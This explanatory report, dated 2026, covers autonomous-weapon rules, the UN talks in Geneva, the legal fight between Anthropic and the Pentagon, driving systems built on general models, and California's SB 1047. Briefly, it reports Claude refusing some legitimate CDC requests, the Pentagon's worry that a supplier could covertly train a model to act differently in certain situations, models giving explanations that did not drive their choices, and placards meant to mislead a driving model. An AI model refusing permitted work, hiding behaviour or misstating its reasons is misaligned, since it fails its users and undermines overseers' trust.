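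The officials who review an autonomous weapon all work for the department that will buy it, and one of them runs the department's purchasing. Britain's transport minister also has an interest in self-driving cars succeeding, but does not buy them. In the Pentagon's defence, outside reviewers would need access to secret information about weapons and enemy tactics, and its own officials have strong reasons to reject a weapon that might hit American troops. Their reasons to protect foreign civilians are weaker and depend more on the lawyers and the commanders' instructions.

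The test office is somewhat independent because it does not develop or buy weapons. However, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). That cut would make it hard for the office to judge complex software without relying on tests by the weapon's own developers.

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which examined the directive with Human Rights Watch, warned that it could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) partly agreed. They thought the revision, which grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart, made a vague process clear enough for officials to follow but set no major new limits on weapons. A clear process helps developers plan, but it also helps enforcement by making it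 harder for them to claim they didn't know a weapon needed approval.

Outsiders don't know whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service reported that the senior officials were not known to have reviewed any weapon. When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked at a briefing in January 2023 whether they had reviewed any since, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published even the total number of reviews. Secrecy about a weapon's design is easy to justify, but an enemy would learn very little from the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year. Without those numbers, outsiders can judge the review only by its written rules.

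### The directive in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to produce it and required the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It could have issued one without publishing it, but the law would still require it to inform the defence committees.

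The president's order could lead to looser or tighter rules. It tells national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. On the directive itself, the order calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, but does not specify whether the senior review should continue.

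The order added to an argument over definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "fully autonomous", which the directive does not define. The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with the human out of the loop, but the directive's autonomous category also includes weapons that a person supervises. Two officials could therefore promise to restrict fully autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether that covers a supervised drone.

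The definitions also determine which weapons need review. If a new version of the directive treated "lorries of this model inside this box" as a specific target group, the searching drone would be classed as semi-autonomous and no longer need the three officials' approval, even though the drone itself had not changed.

The Pentagon has been reorganising to acquire drones faster. At the start of July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for both offensive and defensive unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct forces across the services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service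 secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The Pentagon has approved the mission of the Autonomous Warfare Command, but the command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained the 30 November memo confirming the approval and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The department plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Creating a combatant command requires a statute, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

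Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could include the power to buy its own weapons. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which already has similar buying powers, to submit weapons for the senior review. A new version would need to add the Autonomous Warfare Command, or at least make clear who submits its weapons. The command's mission is to build unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, so it could give the reviewers more work than any other part of the military and would have more reason to ask for waivers.

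Congress may put the existing review into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would do so, as Liang describes. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish the review by rewriting the directive. The draft would also make "appropriate" human judgment more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. The committee took parts of this from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. His aim was to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

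The Senate draft would also set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which American regulators do not have even for self-driving cars. If a drone nearly hit the wrong lorry in an exercise, for instance, testers of other drones could look for the same fault. The House committee's shorter version would have the Pentagon update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves most of the details to it. Congress had not passed a final bill by 5 December 2026.

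## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, although countries have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026, government experts agreed on a description of these weapons and a set of possible rules for them. In November, a conference of the 128 countries involved failed to start negotiations on a binding treaty. It gave the experts two more years to draft an agreement but did not decide whether that agreement would be legally binding.

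### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The Convention itself contains mainly general provisions, and its limits on weapons are in separate protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Countries that want limits on autonomous weapons mostly want to add another protocol.

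CCW members decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal. Countries with the largest arsenals have a reason to take part because nobody can outvote them, and any limit they accept is likely to matter. Under this rule, members agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before armies had put such lasers into wide use. But the Convention has created no new law limiting weapons in the past 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The Convention's 2003 protocol on leftover explosives mostly concerns clearing them up.

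### From informal meetings to an agreed text

CCW members agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, one a year from 2014 to 2016. Members then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members. In 2019 the group adopted 11 non-binding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

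The group's instructions changed slowly. In 2021 members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the parts of a possible agreement, binding or not. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group from 2024, wrote a draft called the rolling text and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings.

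Disputes over procedure took up some of the time. Before the members' annual meeting in November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers such as campaign groups. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that the members met informally instead. The following year's meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

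Support for a treaty still grew. In September 2025, Brazil told the group that 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, more than 70 were ready, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 4 September 2026, with the group's last session about to end, in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets talks continue past a deadline. The group adopted its report that night.

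### Ban some weapons and restrict the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in war and promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others.

The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand and predict. A drone that keeps learning after launch might fall under this ban if its commander could not tell what it would attack. The laws of war already forbid attacks whose effects an army cannot limit, so the ban would mostly spell out an existing rule.

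The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. A weapon that looks for soldiers must recognise when one of them is wounded or trying to surrender, because the laws of war then protect that soldier. A weapon that looks for tanks does not have to judge what the people inside are doing. The ICRC writes in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire them.

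All other autonomous weapons would be legal, with limits on their targets, duration, area of operation and scale of force. The ICRC wants them to attack only things that are military by nature, such as warships, missiles and radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may have gone back to carrying commuters by the time a weapon finds it. By the same reasoning, the drone that searches a marked area for supply lorries might be acceptable if only the army used that model of lorry, but not if haulage companies used it too.

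Software may one day recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened soldier does, and a government that opposes the ban on targeting people could raise this in reply. The ICRC's proposal, however, does not depend on soldiers being reliable. An army can train and punish a soldier who makes a mistake, but a software fault may recur in every copy of the weapon.

### What the experts agreed

The experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage targets by itself. Before the group adopted the description, in den Bosch stated for the record that neither the designer's purpose nor the weapon's main function matters. A drone with an autonomous mode is therefore covered even if its maker sells it as remotely piloted.

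According to the United Nations transcript of the session, In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets" in nearly the same way as the Pentagon does. A formation that officers have picked out is such a group, but a type of target is not. The drone that searches for lorries would be autonomous under both the Pentagon's definition and the one discussed in Geneva.

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts changed the word order of its central phrase on human control. Its *Rolling Text* (December 2025) required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The September report refers to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" describes only the judgment, so control might come from a timer or a geographical limit in the software.

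Israel had objected that the older phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Britain argued that people are only one of the ways armed forces control their weapons. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. These exchanges appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts. The agreed text allows people to exercise control directly or indirectly. Bangladesh warned that "indirectly" could reduce human involvement to a formality.

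Countries also disagreed about how long human control must last. One proposal would have required people to keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore pointed out that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC took a middle position, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack but does not always require direct control of the weapon. A commander could control a drone's effects by limiting where and for how long it may search.

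The report also covers responsibility for a weapon's use and ways to reduce risk over its life, such as testing. It does not ban weapons that target people. On 3 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph telling countries not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some countries rejected "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties they already had. Austria regretted the deletion and later complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

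Even the wording that stayed in the report may create no new obligations. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no legal standard beyond existing law and that the report would not be a step towards a treaty. France thought the report could support treaty negotiations, but listed gaps in it, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

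### The November conference

The CCW holds a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year.

Most countries at the conference wanted a binding treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to it, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The military powers took different positions:

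- The United States opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty and preferred voluntary norms. In September it had praised the experts' definition but asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies.
- Russia maintained that existing law is enough. It had said in September that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each country should choose its own form of human control. At the conference it also raised procedural objections.
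- Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the experts' report and kept everyone on board, but in September it did not ask for that mandate to be a negotiating one.
- France said it could accept treaty negotiations but would work towards whatever mandate could win consensus.
- Germany has supported the two-part approach since at least 2022. Before the conference it joined Belgium, France and Singapore in a paper on how the work could continue.
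- China supported developing rules within the Convention and called for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, without saying that it should lead to a treaty.

The September statements come from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. These statements were opening positions, and Britain, France and China had left themselves room to accept more than they asked for.

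The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. It told the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The experts will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Members put off that decision until the drafting is done. They also have not decided whether to ban weapons that target people.

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that members had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described the result as "pushing the can down the road", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate goes slightly further than earlier ones. In 2021 the group was told to "elaborate" only possible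 measures, and now it is to produce an instrument. Any member can still block the instrument in 2028.

### Votes in the General Assembly

A majority of countries can outvote the military powers in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons are not binding. Draft resolutions on autonomous weapons go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member. In 2023 the committee approved its first draft on the subject by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The vote was 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025.

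Russia voted against all three drafts. The United States voted for the first and against the 2025 draft, which became resolution 80/57. In that resolution, the UN General Assembly asked CCW members to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations". The votes show that only a small minority of countries oppose a treaty, but that minority now includes the two with the largest nuclear arsenals. A country that votes for talks may still oppose a ban once the talks begin.

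### Whether autonomy is too hard to define

One explanation for the slow progress is that nobody can define autonomy well enough to ban it. The Etzionis raised this difficulty in 2017, while calling for a pause in developing autonomous weapons. Many missiles already steer themselves, and some ships' guns have long been able to fire automatically at incoming missiles. A broad definition would include these weapons, which few navies would give up, while a narrow one might include nothing that anybody builds. China, for example, has proposed banning only weapons that combine several extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started.

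The events of 2026 count against the view that the lack of an agreed definition was the main obstacle. In September the United States said that an agreed definition had "long eluded us" and that the group had now found one, but the treaty mandate still failed in November.

Countries may agree less than they appear to. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether the outcome is "Consensus Without Agreement". In den Bosch himself called the definition a working one, and Turkey stressed that it leaves future understandings open. Countries that accepted the definition for a non-binding report might dispute its wording if it determined which of their weapons were legal.

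Under the two-part approach, though, the definition only has to identify the weapons that the treaty covers, since the treaty would ban some of them and restrict the others. The ICRC's wording for one ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This is almost the same as the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty, which more than 160 countries have accepted.

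Checking compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons is harder than defining them. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but an army could install a drone's autonomous mode after the inspection. Governments that distrust each other may therefore reject even a clear ban.

### Whether the military powers want limits

The other explanation is that the leading military powers do not want binding limits, and the consensus rule lets them block any proposal. Russia's statements that it sees no need for new restrictions support this. The United States, by contrast, has accepted limits that it can change or interpret by itself, but not a treaty that other countries could hold it to. The Pentagon has its own rules on autonomous weapons, and in 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries joined.

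Opponents of a treaty may be self-interested, but their arguments could still be right. A country that obeyed a ban could lose a war to one that cheated, particularly if jamming cut the link between its drones and their pilots. Existing law also already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Supporters of a treaty answer that this law places duties on people and states, not machines, which can leave nobody clearly responsible when a weapon chooses the wrong target. In den Bosch described this argument to Reuters in March 2026, as ThePrint reported.

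The low military value of blinding lasers also helps explain why states agreed to ban them under the CCW. They offered armies little that other weapons did not, and the protocol still allowed lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Autonomy could be useful in almost every kind of weapon, so the powers would give up much more by accepting a ban.

This second explanation fits the evidence better, but the military powers disagree among themselves. France has an advanced arms industry and said it could accept treaty negotiations. Press accounts do not list India among the main opponents of the mandate, though it wanted more deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. The difficulty of checking compliance connects the two explanations, because a government has more reason to refuse a limit if it cannot tell whether its rivals are observing it.

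### Treaties made outside the consensus forum

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as countries have done twice for other weapons. In 1996, CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, failed to get them and withdrew from the talks. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty. In 2006, CCW members could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway began separate talks, and 107 countries adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

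The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but the landmine treaty still had large effects. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the treaty stigmatized production and trade even for countries outside it. The United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines for decades.

The treaties banning cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines have both weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States, which has joined neither, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it. A treaty without the main military powers can change behaviour in peacetime, but its members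 may leave when they think they are most likely to need the weapon.

The cluster-munition treaty also shows how negotiators can get past a problem of definition. It exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if, among other conditions, each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms and can detect and attack a single target. Engineers can check the number and the weight. Oddly, given the present debate, the treaty treats a bomblet's ability to find its own target as a reason to allow it, because such a bomblet is less likely to kill people at random or lie unexploded.

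The 98 countries that Stop Killer Robots counted would be an obvious base for a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. Such a treaty could ban weapons that target people, which the experts' report does not. However, South Africa, which wants a binding treaty, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, and South Korea and India warned against splitting the work between forums. They fear competing sets of rules and a treaty without the countries whose weapons matter most.

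Public pressure would be harder to build, too. Mines and cluster bomblets injured farmers and children for years after wars ended, and anyone could see what had hurt them. A drone's wreck does not show whether a pilot or software chose the target. According to activists cited by ABC News, autonomous drones have struck targets in a few conflicts, but their use is not yet widespread. Like the ban on blinding lasers, a treaty made now could therefore prevent harm instead of responding to it, but its supporters have fewer victims to point to.

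### Why the driving rules passed

People who want to regulate uses of AI often expect narrow systems to be easier to regulate than general ones, and in one respect the Geneva talks are evidence for this. Because the experts were discussing one kind of machine, they could be specific about targets, time, area and who is responsible for an attack, and few of those terms would make sense in a rule for a chatbot.

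But the narrow subject did not produce a binding rule. Governments did adopt UN rules for self-driving cars, and even the set that the United States can use needed a consensus. Common rules let car makers sell the same vehicle in many countries, and safer cars in one country do not make its neighbours less secure. A rule on weapons requires each government to give up something it may need and trust its rivals to do the same. How narrow a system is affects how precisely officials can write a rule for it, but is a poor guide to whether governments will want to accept that rule.

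## General models in weapons and cars

Regulators of cars and weapons mostly judge finished machines, but a company can now build part of a machine on a general-purpose model that another company trained. In 2026 this led to a legal fight between the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which develops one such model, Claude. Car makers face a similar problem as they adopt models that can read signs and describe scenes.

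### The two uses that Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the military use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, among other things. The terms prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, nor could it alter or switch off a model the military had installed. Claude's commercial version has stronger built-in safeguards. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used that version in 2025, Claude refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

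The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons overlapped only partly with Anthropic's terms. The directive would apply if the military built Claude into a drone that selected its own targets, but senior officials could approve that drone, whereas Anthropic's terms ruled it out. If Claude only suggested targets to an officer, the directive probably would not apply, and Anthropic's terms seem to have had the same gap. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He said such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

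In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. This policy conflicted with Anthropic's terms, and there was no statute on which restrictions a supplier of general models could impose.

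### The argument over who decides

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, the company said the military would have to call it in real time for an exception to a prohibition. A commander under attack cannot wait while a company decides whether a use counts as autonomous warfare. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they can't remove Anthropic's management.

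The Pentagon also argued that a supplier that disapproved of its customer's plans could secretly train the next version of a model to behave differently in certain situations. The customer's tests might miss the change, because nobody can fully inspect how a large model arrives at its answers. In court, though, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on whether it could trust the company.

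Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, but he argued that Anthropic knew where its own model failed and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. An engine maker gives a similar warning when it tells an air force not to exceed a certain temperature. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not protect Americans enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the two limits.

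The comparison with an engine works for weapons but less well for surveillance. Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a technical fault. But the company also objected to surveillance that worked as planned, and engineers have no special authority to decide whether a government should conduct such surveillance.

### From a contract dispute to the courts

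On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that he said could force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban.

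On 3 March, Hegseth turned to two procurement laws that let him exclude risky suppliers from sensitive computer systems. A 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system, and a 2018 law covers similar risks from "any person". Congress did not write either law to settle how the military may use AI.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The other case was in California, where Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it publicly, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also held that openly insisting on contract terms is not the covert sabotage that the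 2010 law covers.

The government's conduct had weakened its case. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he labelled it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here". The Pentagon's only written justification was a four-page memorandum.

The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

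The judges had indicated their views at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that the model was unpredictable. Neomi Rao, who joined it, called the model "a fundamental black box". Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". If unpredictability alone were enough to justify the designation, the Pentagon could exclude any developer of general models. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress itself had described the threats it had in mind.

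On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that month that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

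Meanwhile, the Pentagon replaced Claude. In September, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). By early October, it had told the BBC that it no longer used Anthropic's products, even in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data-analysis software. Even if Anthropic won in court, the Pentagon would not have to resume using its products, since Lin's ruling left it free to choose its suppliers.

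### Whether the contract filled a gap

For about two years, Anthropic's terms set stricter limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance than Congress had. The weapons directive allows autonomous weapons that pass its review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive or waive the review. Surveillance law applied to the government's use of Claude, but Anthropic believed it allowed too much.

The limit was weak, however. Anthropic had no technical means of monitoring or enforcing its terms, so it had to trust the military to obey them. The terms also bound only Anthropic's customers. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. A buyer with several suppliers can avoid any one company's restrictions by switching, though switching causes some delay and the new model may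 be worse.

Contracts are also a poor way to make public rules because the public rarely sees them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. And a supplier may choose limits the public wouldn't want. Another company might refuse to let its model help with missile defence, for instance, and voters would have no more say over that decision.

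The Pentagon was right that a company should not have the final say over how a democracy wages war or monitors its citizens. But that is a reason for Congress to limit the Pentagon's use of AI, rather than to leave the Pentagon bound only by existing law. A statute could bind every supplier and every future defence secretary, and courts could enforce it without having to decide whether a contractor that refuses the Pentagon's terms is comparable to a saboteur.

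### Driving systems built on general models

In 2024, Waymo researchers published EMMA, an experimental driving system they built by training Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, further on driving data. EMMA receives camera images and text giving the route and the car's recent positions. It then writes, also in text, where the car should be over the next few seconds. When the researchers had EMMA first describe the scene and the objects that mattered, its planning improved by nearly 7 percent.

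EMMA needed a lot of computing power, could handle only a few images at a time and could not use lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance on Waymo's cars. Waymo gives a general model a smaller role in its taxis, where a vision-language model trained using Gemini helps the fast, sensor-based system with unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning ahead, the fast system may correctly detect room to pass, while the vision-language model may recognise the fire as a reason to turn round. Other software then plans a path, which goes through a separate check before the car follows it.

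In 2025, the chip company Nvidia published Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that other companies can build on. It is based on a more general Nvidia model for reasoning about the physical world, and it produces a path for the car along with a short explanation of what the car should do and why. Nvidia expects car developers to train smaller models on Alpamayo's outputs and install those in vehicles. The model in a car may then inherit both skill and mistakes from a model that the car's developer did not train.

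### Testing a bounded task with an unbounded model

Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model remains general-purpose after developers train it further for one task, because it still relies on what it learned in its original training. They say narrow systems are easier to test because they have a clear purpose, a definable range of inputs and reproducible results.

A car built on a general model still has a clear purpose, so testers can measure whether it stops for school buses, keeps out of closed lanes and avoids crashes. This makes it much easier to test than a chatbot. Testers don't need to know whether the model can write poetry or answer legal questions, unless those abilities affect its driving.

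The range of inputs is harder to define. A regulator can confine a car to one city in dry weather, but cannot list everything that might appear on its streets. That was already true of older driving systems, but companies add general models specifically to handle scenes their engineers did not anticipate. Good results on a hundred familiar scenes are therefore little evidence that a model can do that job. A model that reads text can also fail in new ways. It might be misled by an advertisement or by a placard that someone holds up to confuse it, whereas a narrow sign detector only has to recognise a stop sign.

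Engineers can repeat a test if they fix the model's version and settings, but the result may not hold after an update. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an ordinary software release. Replacing a car's underlying general model with a newer one could change how the car interprets thousands of scenes at once, including some it used to handle well. The car maker would need to repeat much of its testing, even if the new model scored higher on average.

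Written explanations such as Alpamayo's may help engineers find faults. But a model can give a plausible reason that did not determine its choice of path, so an investigator would still have to check the explanation against sensor data and repeated simulations.

The Pentagon faced the same task when it adopted Claude. Before it approved each new version for operations, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested the model with prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with people's. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. The tests gave useful evidence about the jobs the testers had in mind, but could not rule out the hidden changes the Pentagon later said it feared.

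### Whether to regulate the product or the supplier

The case for regulating the finished car is strong because the risk depends on the whole vehicle. A general model that sometimes misreads a scene may be safe in a car with lidar and an independent emergency brake, but dangerous in a car that relies on the model alone. Only the car maker knows how the parts work together. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already makes one company responsible for each authorised car, whatever software the car uses. That company can refuse to buy a model unless the supplier provides the evidence regulators want.

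This approach fails if the supplier hides something or doesn't know that it matters. The Japanese company Takata sold airbag inflators that could explode, and some of its employees falsified test data. Tens of millions of cars from many brands had the inflators, and each car maker depended on Takata's honesty. A faulty general model could spread the same way, and car makers would find it harder to inspect than an inflator.

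Suppliers should therefore have some duties too, but these can be much narrower than foreseeing every use. A company that knowingly sells a model for use in cars could be required to keep the approved version available, give notice before changing it, report known faults to every car maker that uses it, and open its test records to investigators. If a developer learned from a chatbot customer that its model confuses left and right in mirrored images, for example, car makers would hear about it before an accident. Such duties are harder to apply to a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, because it may not know who has put the model into a car. The car maker would then have to do the checking itself or choose another model.

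The two conclusions are compatible for cars, because the regulator would still approve or recall the finished vehicle, while the supplier would have to provide information that nobody else has. Weapons need a further rule because the Pentagon buys the model, decides how to use it and reviews the result. Requiring suppliers to disclose faults would help the Pentagon's testers, but would not determine whether the military may use a reliable model for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. If Congress does not settle that question, the answer will depend on which suppliers the Pentagon can find and what terms they accept.

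## American laws on general AI models

Congress has passed no law on how companies develop general AI models. California and New York have passed such laws, which apply to the developer whether its model is used in a car, a bank or a chatbot. Both states did so after Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, in September 2024.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered a model if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill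 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

California's vetoed AI safety bill would have required developers to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, describes this as strict liability, which normally means liability without fault. The final bill was milder, because it required developers to take reasonable care. Fines for a harmful violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations.

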